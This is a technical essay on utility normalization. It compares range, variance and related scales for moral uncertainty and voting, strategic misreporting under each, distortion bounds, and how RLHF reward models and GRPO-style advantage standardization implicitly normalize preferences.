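If a theory values lives equally and sets no limit on their number, its range over all conceivable options is infinite. Dividing by that range would give every finite difference a weight of zero. Averaging the range over decisions can avoid this, because each decision may involve a finite number of lives, but the average may still be infinite.

Suppose that more important decisions are rarer. Each decision has two options, and the gap between them is 2 with probability 3/4, 4 with probability 3/16, 8 with probability 3/64, and so on. The average range is

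(3/4) × 2 + (3/16) × 4 + (3/64) × 8 + … = 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3

With two options, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so the average variance is

(3/4) × 1 + (3/16) × 4 + (3/64) × 16 + … = 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + …

which has no finite total. Variance normalization would give this party no weight against a party with a finite variance. If both parties had infinite variances, their relative weight would be undefined. Averaging the standard deviations instead would give 1.5, but the argument from the power to change decisions requires the average of the squares. If the gaps quadrupled at each step instead of doubling, the average range would be infinite too.

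Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example in which a theory's influence is finite in every decision but has no finite average. Successive decisions contribute 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum grows without limit. Their proof excludes such cases by assumption.

Another solution is to ignore decisions above some limit, but the weights then depend on the limit. In the first example, keeping the ten smallest gaps covers stakes up to about a thousand and gives a standard deviation of 2.7. Keeping the forty smallest covers stakes up to about a trillion and gives 5.5, so raising the limit a billionfold only halves the party's weight. If the scale were instead the range over all the included options, it would grow as fast as the limit, and the party's weight would fall by a factor of about a billion.

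### Mirror images, copies and irrelevant facts

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong compares five schemes by whether the scale stays the same under each of three changes: reversing a party's preferences, adding a copy of an option, and dividing a situation into several versions that every party regards as equivalent.

| Scheme | Reversed preferences | Copied options | Equivalent situations |
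|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-difference | Yes | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |

The last column is the least obvious. Armstrong's options are policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation that might arise. Suppose a proposal may arrive in red ink with probability q or in blue ink with probability 1 − q. Nobody cares about the ink, and the choices are the same in both cases. A policy can still respond differently to the two colours. If X is the utility of the response to red and Y the utility of the response to blue, the policy's expected utility is

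qX + (1 − q)Y

Its highest possible value is q max X + (1 − q) max X = max X, the same as if there were only one colour. The same reasoning applies to the lowest value and to the mean, so range, mean-max and mean-min normalization are unaffected. If all policies are equally likely, X and Y are independent and have the same variance. The variance of the expected utility is then

[q² + (1 − q)²] × Var(X)

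which is smaller than Var(X) whenever both colours are possible. With two equally likely colours, it is half as large.

Splitting a proposal into versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail can change the relative weights. Suppose Ann cares only about a road proposal and Bob only about a school proposal. The two proposals are equally likely to arrive and matter equally to them, so r = 1 and their weights are equal. If the road proposal could come in either of two equally likely ink colours, Ann's variance halves and her weight relative to Bob's rises by 41%. With a hundred equally likely colours, her relative weight would be ten times its original value.

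Armstrong considers this a big worry, because no list of situations can leave out every irrelevant detail. But the problem comes from calculating the variance over complete policies. The broad scale that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer instead takes the variance within each decision and averages it across decisions. Splitting a decision into two equivalent versions, each with half the probability, doesn't change that average, so their scheme passes the test that variance fails in the table.

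Copied options are a more serious problem for variance normalization. One solution is to make copies share a single option's probability, so that three copies of S together count as much as one. But this requires deciding what counts as a copy. A train at 9:00 and another at 9:01 are almost the same option, so if trains leave every minute for an hour, rail travel could count as one option or sixty.

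Armstrong concludes that range normalization, though simplistic, "has all the possible nice properties". It passes all three tests, but it passes the test for copies because it ignores everything between the best and worst options. That is also why Sophie's absolutist theory had so much influence. All five schemes would fail a further test, not shown in the table, in which a dominated option such as S is deleted.

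Range normalization also depends on options that may be hard to find. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that listing every possible policy is often impossible, so the scale needs to be easy to estimate from a sample. The commenter thinks this favours some form of variance normalization. If one policy in a million is far worse than the rest, a random sample of a thousand has about a 0.1% chance of including it, and without it the estimated range may be far too small. Rare extremes can also distort an estimate of the variance, but an extreme that is very rare and not too large has little effect on the variance, while it can still determine the range.

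### Regret after learning

Even a scale based on agreed probabilities can produce weights that a person later regrets. Wei Dai described this problem in 2014 and raises it again in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date*. Under total utilitarianism, far more is at stake if the universe can support more lives. A person using a scale that averages over the possible sizes of the universe will devote almost all their efforts to total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none if it is smaller.

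Suppose a donor gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and to a theory that cares only about people alive today. Her whole budget would be worth 1 unit to the second theory whatever the size of the universe. To total utilitarianism, it would be worth 1 unit in a small universe and 10,000 in a large one. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe is large. If each theory's scale is the expected value of having the whole budget, the second theory's scale is 1 and total utilitarianism's is

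0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 101

If she then learns that the universe is small, the budget is worth 1/101 ≈ 0.01 under total utilitarianism and 1 under the other theory, so she gives total utilitarianism nothing. If she learns that it is large, the budget is worth 10,000/101 ≈ 99 under total utilitarianism, and she gives it everything. If she instead recalculated the scale after learning the universe's size, the theories would have equal stakes in either case and might each receive half of the budget.

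In reply, Armstrong suggests computing a separate scale for each possible size of the universe. The theories would then have equal stakes whatever the decision-maker learned. But a unit of value in a small universe would count 10,000 times as much as one in a large universe, though total utilitarianism treats them as equal. Armstrong notices that the theory gets less weight in larger universes and asks whether there is a better solution.

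Before the size of the universe is known, separate scales also have a lower expected value than the fixed scale according to both theories. With separate scales, the donor always splits her budget equally, and the expected value is about 50.5 units according to total utilitarianism and 0.5 according to the other theory. With the fixed scale, these rise to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, because each theory gets the budget in the case that accounts for most of its expected stakes.

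This is a good defence of the fixed scale for a donor who adopts the scale while she is still uncertain, but a weaker one for someone who starts thinking about moral uncertainty only after learning that the universe is small. A scale based on her fundamental prior would still give total utilitarianism almost no weight, even though she never made the bargain that would justify this.

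## Incentives to misreport preferences

The calculations so far have used Ann's and Bob's true utilities. A group usually has to ask people for these numbers, and people may give false answers to get a better result. If the group added the reported numbers, Bob could multiply his by a thousand and decide the outcome alone. Dividing each person's numbers by a measure of their spread cancels the multiplication.

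Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, lists this protection among seven reasons why computer scientists normalize utilities. Three others are that results should not depend on arbitrary units, that what matters is how much of their maximum utility people get, and that equal scales resemble equal votes. Another is that a number between 0 and 1 can represent the probability that someone will like an item. The last two concern mathematical guarantees about how good the outcome is.

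### Lies that survive normalization

Marginal-value normalization only partly protects against misreporting unless people actually have to pay. Ann can claim that an extra $100 is worth 1 point to her instead of 4, which changes the winner from R to P, just as a real change in her need for money would.

Under the other schemes, Bob can misreport by changing the pattern of his numbers. With range normalization and honest reports, P beats Q by 140 to 135. If Bob reports 0 for P, his range is still 100, but P's total falls to 100 and Q wins. Bob gains because Q is worth 60 to him and P only 40. If he instead reports 0 for everything except R, P and R tie, and a coin flip between them is worth 70 to him.

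The table shows what this second lie does under six schemes if Ann is honest.

| Scheme | Winner if Bob is honest | P's total after the lie | R's total after the lie | Winner after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-max | P | 1.71 | 1.20 | P |
| Range | P | 1.00 | 1.00 | P and R tie |
| Variance | Q | 2.35 | 2.68 | R |
| Mean-difference | Q | 1.88 | 3.00 | R |
| Mean-min | P | 2.40 | 6.00 | R |
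| Median-deviation | R | 2.40 | 6.00 | R |

If someone cares about only one of six options, their utilities have a small spread by most measures, so dividing by the spread makes that preference count for more. Under mean-max normalization, Bob needs a different lie. If he reports 100 for R, 99 for S and T, and 0 for the rest, R wins with 1.99 against P's 1.71.

Under the random-dictator scale, Bob can also gain by lying. If he reports Q as worth 50 instead of 60, P and R tie for first, and he gets the coin flip between them, which is worth 70 to him. Under Nash's rule, with S as the fallback and lotteries allowed, he gets the same coin flip by reporting 0 for everything except R. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalization that respects unanimity sometimes rewards lying, unless it makes one party a dictator.

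### Why range voting tends towards approval voting

In range voting, voters give each option a score from 0 to 1, and the highest total wins. Approval voting allows only the scores 0 and 1. In a large electorate, as in the argument from voting power, a ballot's chance of deciding between two options is proportional to the difference between their scores. With u for the voter's true utilities, v for the reported scores and h(x, y) again for the probability density of a near tie, the expected gain from the ballot is proportional to

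Σ h(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y)) × (v(x) − v(y))

with the sum running over all pairs. Each score affects this sum in direct proportion. If raising an option from 0 to 0.1 helps the voter, raising it from 0.9 to 1 helps just as much, so she should give it the full 1. When every pair is equally likely to tie, the best ballot gives 1 to every option she likes more than the average and 0 to every option she likes less.

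*Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (Smith, 2005) proves several versions of this result. *Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014) shows more generally that two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extreme ballots. Range and approval voting meet this condition because every range ballot is a mixture of approval ballots.

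In small groups, however, a voter can do better by scoring honestly than by exaggerating. In one of Smith's examples, a voter values candidates A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0. The other voters' totals for the three are either 1, 1.1 and 1, or 0, 1.1 and 1.2, and she doesn't know which. Her honest scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 elect A in the first case and B in the second. If she scores B at 0 instead, A wins in the first case and C in the second. If she scores B at 1, B wins in both. If the two cases are equally likely, her expected utility is 7.5 with honest scores and 5 with either exaggeration.

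Exaggeration in a large electorate need not make the result worse. Suppose half the voters share Ann's preferences, half share Bob's, and every voter approves the options they like more than average. Ann's half approves P, Q and U, and Bob's half approves Q and R, so Q wins, although honest range voting would select P. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) describes a stronger result by Jean-François Laslier. In his model of a large election, strategic approval voting reaches an equilibrium that elects the option that would beat every other in a two-way majority vote, if one exists.

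Strategic ballots can misrepresent the order of a voter's preferences as well as their strength. Smith considers an election with two liberals and two conservatives. The two liberals will get nearly equal totals, as will the two conservatives, but nobody knows which pair will lead. A voter should give 1 to the better liberal and the better conservative, and 0 to the other two, even if she prefers both liberals to both conservatives.

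### Why variance normalization can reward honesty

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for normalising variance in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that he showed this method resists lying in some circumstances if a party doesn't know what the others want. The political scientist Samuel Merrill had already argued for the same scale on strategic grounds in 1988, under the name "standard-score voting". Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* reproduces his argument.

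The formula for a ballot's expected gain shows why honesty can pay. If every pair is equally likely to tie, the sum is proportional to the covariance of u and v. Variance normalization divides v by its standard deviation, which leaves

(standard deviation of u) × (correlation between u and v)

The voter's true utilities fix the first factor. The second factor, the correlation between her reported scores and her true utilities, reaches its maximum of 1 when the two match, up to a positive scale factor and a constant shift. Exaggerating lowers the correlation, so she does best by reporting honestly.

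In Merrill's example, a voter values four candidates at 100, 70, 50 and 0. Under range voting, an honest ballot has a value of 3,533, which is the true gap times the reported gap, averaged over all pairs of candidates. Reporting 100, 100, 0 and 0 raises this to 4,000. Normalization divides each value by the ballot's standard deviation, which is 36.4 for the honest ballot and 50 for the exaggerated one. The honest ballot then has a value of 3,533/36.4 = 97.1, and the exaggerated ballot 4,000/50 = 80.

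The argument fails if the voter expects some ties to be more likely than others. The group can repair it by computing each person's scale with the same probabilities:

s = √[ Σ h(x, y) × (v(x) − v(y))² ]

Honesty is then best for everyone who agrees with those probabilities. A voter who disagrees can usually gain by overstating her preferences about contests she thinks are more likely than the group assumes. The claim that variance normalization rewards honesty therefore depends on voters agreeing about which outcomes are likely, and real voters rarely do.

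### When voters have seen a poll

Suppose a voter values A at 100, B at 60 and C at 0, and a poll shows that only B and C can win. Under variance normalization, an honest ballot puts B 1.46 units above C. Reporting 50 for A, 100 for B and 0 for C raises the gap to 2.45, which gives her 68% more influence on the contest between B and C. The best range ballot gives 1 to both A and B and increases her influence by 67%. She can therefore still give her favourite the top score on a range ballot, while doing so under variance normalization would reduce her influence on the contest between B and C.

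If A's supporters all behave this way under variance normalization, a poll predicting A's defeat may cause it. Smith analyses a rule that fixes the sum of each voter's squared scores, which creates nearly the same incentives. In his model, with a poll and a very large electorate, voters put all their weight on the two frontrunners, scoring one positively and the other negatively. The frontrunner that more people prefer then wins, as when people cast a single vote for the lesser evil. Smith advocates range voting, but this conclusion follows from the algebra and is a serious objection to using variance normalization in elections.

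Ann and Bob can end up with an even worse result. After Bob reports 0 for everything except R, Ann can respond with 100 for P, 0 for R and 50 for the rest. P then beats R by 3.46 to 2.68. If Bob in turn reports 100 for R, 0 for P and 50 for the rest, all six options tie at 3.46, including S, which both of them rank last.

Quadratic voting with equal budgets has similar weaknesses, because equal budgets equalize variance. If the voter with stakes of 3 and 4 thinks the first contest is twice as likely to be close, her best choice changes from 6 and 8 votes to about 8.3 and 5.5. Voters with identical stakes will therefore have different influence on an issue if they disagree about which contests are close.

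Voters can also collude. Suppose two voters each care about a different issue. Alone, each spends 100 credits to cast 10 votes on their own issue. If each instead spends 50 credits on each issue, they each cast 7.07 votes per issue, and both issues get 14.1 votes instead of 10. The trade works because the first votes on an issue take the fewest credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) studies collusion under this system and shows that it is computationally feasible to check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium. The same trade also increases influence by 41% in standard-score voting, although Accurate Democracy says that coalitions can game that system "only a little".

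### How people vote in experiments

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment held during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, in which 2,340 of about 5,000 invited voters in three cities graded the candidates. Participants used one of several scales, including 0 to 2, −1 to 1 and 0 to 20. In another paper on the experiment, Baujard and colleagues found that voters did not treat the scales as equivalent, partly because a negative grade had a symbolic force that affected some candidates more than others. But the grades −1, 0 and 1 differ from 0, 1 and 2 only by a constant, and adding a constant to a utility function does not change the preferences it represents, so even sincere grades may be poor measurements of utility.

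Baujard, Lebon and Igersheim found in *Yes, grading scales matter!* that more voters avoid the extreme grades when the scale is longer. The experimental grades could not change who became president, so voters had no reason to exaggerate, and the finding does not contradict the prediction that range voting turns into approval voting when they do.

Laboratory experiments are a better test of strategy. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009) studied subjects with single-peaked preferences, meaning that the candidates lie along a line and each subject prefers those closer to an ideal point. Rational-choice theory predicted individual votes very well in one-round and approval elections but poorly in two-round elections, where the best vote is harder to work out. People may also find it hard to manipulate a variance-normalized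 ballot, although a party could tell its supporters what to write.

### Rules that make honesty safe

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any voting rule with at least three possible winners and no element of chance either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying. Allowing lotteries helps only slightly. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, explains that by a later theorem of Gibbard's, random dictatorship is the only rule based solely on rankings that treats voters equally, always selects a unanimous favourite, and never lets a voter gain by lying.

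As the bargaining table showed, Ann and Bob would both do better with a 71% chance of Q and a 29% chance of R. The rule never selects Q, because nobody ranks it first.

Lederer asks whether a rule can be more decisive if it has to remove the incentive to lie for only some voters. One of his rules selects an option that all but k voters rank first, if there is one, and otherwise picks a random voter's favourite. It never rewards lying by voters who care little about compromises, meaning those for whom the gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last. Ann and Bob don't meet this condition even with k = 1, because Ann's gaps are 25 and 75 and Bob's are 40 and 60.

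Chen and Wang (2026), in *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere*, find a similar conflict when an institution must choose the weights of a public index whose variance is fixed at 1. If honest reporting must be everyone's best choice however risk-averse they are, and the outcome must be efficient whenever people hold at most three distinct ideals, the institution can only pick one person's ideal at random with fixed probabilities. The theorem is only an analogy to variance normalization, because it fixes the variance of the outcome rather than of anyone's utilities.

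### What a rule loses by seeing only rankings

Rankings leave less room for exaggeration than scores do, but they omit how much people care. Computer scientists measure the resulting loss in total utility with distortion, which is the largest possible ratio, across all sets of utilities, of the highest total utility of any option to the total utility of the option that the rule selects.

Without normalization, distortion (the ratio of the highest possible total utility to the selected option's total utility) can be unlimited. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) illustrates this with a single voter whose preference is far stronger than everyone else's. Suppose 99 voters value A at 1 and B at 0, while the last voter values A at 0 and B at 1,000,000. Majority rule selects A, although B's total utility is about 10,000 times A's. The last voter's number could be any size, so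 a rule that uses only rankings must select B at least sometimes to guarantee a good total, even though 99 of 100 voters prefer A.

A common remedy is to assume that each voter's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. The worst case for majority rule is then a narrow majority with weak preferences. If 51 voters value A and B at about 0.5 each but slightly prefer A, and 49 value A at 0 and B at 1, A wins with a total of 25.5 against B's 74.5, a ratio of 2.92. The ratio approaches 3 in larger electorates. If each voter's lowest utility is 0 and highest is 1, majority rule always selects the option with the higher total, and the ratio is 1. The rule and the ballots are the same in both cases, so the worst-case guarantee comes largely from the normalization.

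*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) reduces this dependence by proving a bound for all utility functions whose values are each at most 1 and sum to at least 1. This covers several normalizations, but still excludes cases where one voter has a million times as much at stake as another.

These bounds therefore don't show that a rule serves people's real welfare unless the normalization measures it. Aziz's seventh reason makes them useful without interpersonal comparisons. In the range-normalized example, U totals 125 and the maximum total is 140. No other option can give both Ann and Bob more than 140/125 = 1.12 times what U gives them, because its total would then exceed 140. Multiplying all of Bob's numbers by ten doesn't change this ratio for either person. But the guarantee is weak, because U satisfies it even though Q dominates U.

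### Honesty as evidence of fairness

The case for honesty under variance normalization doesn't show that equal variance is fair, because any fixed weights preserve the same incentive, and even a dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie. If the group multiplied Bob's normalized utilities by five, the ballot most correlated with his true utilities would still be the honest one, and the same would be true for Ann.

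The honesty argument also adds little to the argument from voting power, because both assume that every pair of options is equally likely to tie and depend on the same squared gaps. Theories don't report their own preferences, so the honesty argument is relevant to moral uncertainty only if someone can misrepresent the theories.

Among people, resistance to lying matters for fairness. Lederer points out that manipulation takes resources, such as knowledge of how others will vote, that people do not have in equal amounts. Two voters with the same preferences should have the same influence, but after a poll, the one who has read it can have 68% more influence on the close contest. A group that adopts variance normalization to give its members an equal say would then fail to do so, even if the scale would be fair with honest reports.

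## Normalizing reward functions in machine learning

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also combine the preferences of people who disagree, usually without choosing a scale explicitly. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit one reward function to all the comparisons. They then train the language model to give answers that this function scores highly. Annotators don't report utilities, so the scale comes from the statistical model that turns their choices into numbers.

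### The unit hidden in preference data

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people tend to choose the option they like better but sometimes choose the other. The probability that a person chooses x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where β measures how reliably the person's choices follow their utilities. If β is 0, every choice is a coin flip, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. The logarithm of the odds of choosing x is

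β(u(x) − u(y))

so comparisons reveal only the product of β and the utility gap. Doubling someone's utilities and halving their β changes none of the probabilities. If Ann chooses P over Q 73% of the time, her log odds are about 1. If Bob chooses Q over P 95% of the time, his are about 2.9. Bob may care three times as much, or he may be three times as consistent, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't tell us which.

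Treating the fitted numbers as comparable across people is therefore a normalization, with

s = 1/β

which is the gap at which a person chooses the better option 73% of the time. This scale resembles Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase in pleasure, and it has a similar drawback. Suppose Ann answers in a hurry, so that her β is 0.01 per point while Bob's is 0.02. Then r = 100/50 = 2, and R wins. If she took as much care as Bob, r would be 1 and P would win.

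Even numerical ratings are hard to compare between people. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some annotators stretch a 0-to-100 scale and others compress it, while standard training discards the record of who gave which rating. It proposes calibrating each rater separately. But someone who uses the whole scale may feel more strongly than other raters, or may just tend to give extreme scores, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

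### What a pooled reward measures

Developers usually fit one reward function to everybody's comparisons instead of estimating each person's utilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a reward as a hidden social welfare function, because the choice of comparisons and fitting method determines how the reward resolves disagreements. The same is true of direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

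*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) draws on an earlier finding that the pooled reward ranks options by the share of their comparisons they win. Suppose Ann and Bob each compare every pair of the six options equally often, and both have the same β. If they choose their best option over their worst 73% of the time, P wins 56.7% of its comparisons and Q wins 56.2%, so P gets the highest reward. If they do so 95% of the time, Q wins 64.2% and P wins 63.3%, so Q gets the highest reward, even though their preferences haven't changed. As choices become more reliable, large gaps count for less relative to small ones, because a probability already close to 1 can't rise much further.

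Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* how badly this can misrepresent average utility. In one version of their example, 70% of people prefer answer x to answer y by 1 unit, 30% prefer y by 10 units, and β is 1 for everyone. Average utility favours y by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 units. But the first group chooses x 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so x wins 51.2% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Raising the minority's preference from 10 units to 1,000 makes almost no difference, since they already choose y nearly every time.

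Aouad and colleagues also derive each person's weight in the pooled reward. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that feature differences between paired answers are normally distributed. The pooled reward is then proportional to a weighted sum of individual utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is their probability of choosing the first answer. For a given pair, p(1 − p) is 0.25 if the person is equally likely to choose either answer and 0.0099 if they have a 99% chance of choosing one of them.

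Aouad and colleagues conclude that the pooled reward ignores the most decisive people in the limit. This overstates the effect, because the same people have larger utility gaps in units of 1/β. Multiplying each person's weight by the standard deviation of their gaps gives their overall influence:

| Standard deviation of gaps | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
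| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

Influence levels off at about 0.4 instead of falling to zero. For decisive people, weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so pooling their comparisons amounts to variance normalization. For people who choose almost at random, the weights are nearly equal, and pooling adds their utilities in units of 1/β. A developer who fits a single reward therefore mixes these two scales, depending on how decisive the annotators are.

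Aouad and colleagues instead propose the sign estimator, which uses only the majority choice in each pair of answers. If individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, the majority always favours the answer with the higher average utility. The example with x and y is not symmetrical, so the sign estimator also selects x there.

Their experiment used 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a summary of a real person's survey answers. Standard RLHF ranked about 12% of 43,834 pairs of answers differently from the average utility, and the sign estimator about 8%. But they derived each simulated person's utilities from that person's choice probabilities, so their measure of success also treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences.

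### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the worst-case loss by distortion, as for voting rules, but with average utility in place of total utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If each person provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

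For someone who would choose an option worth 0 over an option worth 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

With this β, a very small utility gap of ε raises the probability of choosing the better option by about 1.15ε above one half, while a gap of 1 raises it by 0.49. The bound is the ratio of these two slopes, so weak preferences can affect the data 1.15/0.49 = 2.34 times as much per unit of utility as strong ones.

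To see why no method can do better, suppose that 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. People in the minority choose the special answer over another 99% of the time, and people in the majority do so 39% of the time, so the special answer wins about half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other answers are also even, because each person values those answers equally. The comparisons therefore don't reveal which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of each other answer is 0.081.

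Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It selects a lottery over answers that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted lottery. Developers usually permit only lotteries close to the original model's behaviour. Because the selected lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against the permitted lottery with the highest average utility, the ratio of slopes limits how much lower its average utility can be.

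RLHF does worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on how far training may change the model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 5.5 in this example, and for large β it is at least about twice the bound. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β.

The proof of the exponential growth uses a case with three answers. In a version with β = 4.6, 96% of people value answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while 4% value B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between C and one of the other two answers. B wins 4.9% of its comparisons with C and A wins 4.4%, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never gives answer C and training can't make C much more likely, RLHF moves the model towards B, which has an average utility of 0.04, against 0.19 for A.

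All these bounds assume that everyone has the same β. In the example with the special answer, suppose the minority values it at only 0.1 but has a β ten times as large. The comparisons would be the same, but the special answer's average utility would be 0.019, lower than that of every other answer. Assuming a common β therefore amounts to comparing utilities between people. Limiting utilities to the interval from 0 to 1 doesn't replace this assumption, because both versions of the example satisfy that limit.

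*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the same assumption but lets the system treat users differently according to their groups. Its method achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the system is allowed to give every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method and 1.28 under Nash learning. Both papers' guarantees concern average utility on the assumed scale, and neither paper argues that the scale is fair.

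### Standardizing the rewards for one prompt

A second normalization occurs while the model is learning from its rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model produces several answers to one prompt, and a reward function scores each of them. The training program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

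Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. This is a narrow form of variance normalization, in which the option set is the few answers the model has just produced.

If there are several rewards, the order of the steps matters. Suppose four answers each receive a reward for correctness, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another for style, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

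| Answer | Correctness | Style | Add, then standardize | Standardize each, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.09 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |

With the first method, style accounts for only 1% of the total's variance and has little effect. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, standardizes each reward separately to prevent one from dominating in this way. With the second method, a correct answer in poor style scores no better than a wrong answer in good style. That would be a mistake if the developer had limited style to 0.1 points because it matters a tenth as much as correctness, but reasonable if 0.1 were just the top of a scoring program's scale. A developer can also standardize both rewards and then multiply style by a chosen weight.

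### Whether to divide at all

Even with one reward, dividing by the standard deviation affects which prompts matter most. If a share p of the answers to a prompt are correct, the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers is

1/√(p(1 − p))

The gap is 2 when half the answers are correct and about 10 when 1% are. Dana's weight is five times Emil's under variance normalization for the same reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions get extra weight.

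*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that when the groups of answers are large, dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards makes training increase the average of 2 arcsin √p across prompts rather than the average of p, where p is the probability of answering a prompt correctly. Raising p from 1% to 5% on a hard prompt then counts about three times as much as raising it from 50% to 54% on another.

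Dr. GRPO, a method from Liu, Chen and colleagues, removes the division by the standard deviation. It also removes a division by the length of the answer, which had weakened the penalty for long incorrect answers. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that score doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that dividing by the standard deviation generally hurt final performance on a number puzzle called Countdown. These papers treat the division as a technical choice about training, and the bias involved is between questions rather than people.

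### Standardizing each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each reward according to its variance to stop the model from improving one reward at the expense of the others. It claims that all the rewards then contribute evenly to the training loss, so developers don't have to tune the reward scales by hand. It reports better results than GRPO on simple decision problems, translation and instruction following.

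*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward within a prompt, adds the results, and standardizes again across a batch of prompts. The paper's main argument is that GRPO loses information. Suppose the model gives two answers, there are two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and one answer earns neither. Under GRPO, the other answer has the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Under GDPO, earning both gives twice the advantage of earning one, before the standardization across the batch.

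In another example, Liu, Dong and colleagues say that GDPO would preserve differences that GRPO loses, but this is true only if the developer weights the two rewards unequally. Three answers receive 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. The two standardized rewards that GDPO adds are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero.

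They first tested the method on tool calling, where a model has to use external software in a required format. Correctness was worth between −3 and 3 points, and correct format was worth 0 or 1. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters five times with each method, which gave these averages:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
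| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

A larger model with 3 billion parameters improved less, from 39.2% accuracy with GRPO to 40.9% with GDPO. The failure without the division is surprising, because once the rewards are added together, dividing does not change the weight of format relative to correctness within a prompt. A possible explanation is that when all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, the remaining differences in format may be too small to learn from unless the division magnifies them.

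In a second test, three models learned to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of text), with one reward for correctness and one for length. On AIME problems, they did as follows:

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
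| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO shortened the answers more than GRPO and lost less accuracy. On some of the other mathematics benchmarks, however, GRPO was slightly more accurate for the two larger models. In a coding test with three rewards, the two methods passed similar shares of the test cases, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

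Equal variance did not give the correctness and length rewards equal influence on what the models learned. Length was much easier to improve, and the smallest model reached almost a full length score within about 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness temporarily fell. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised that model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though 12.3% of its answers were then too long.

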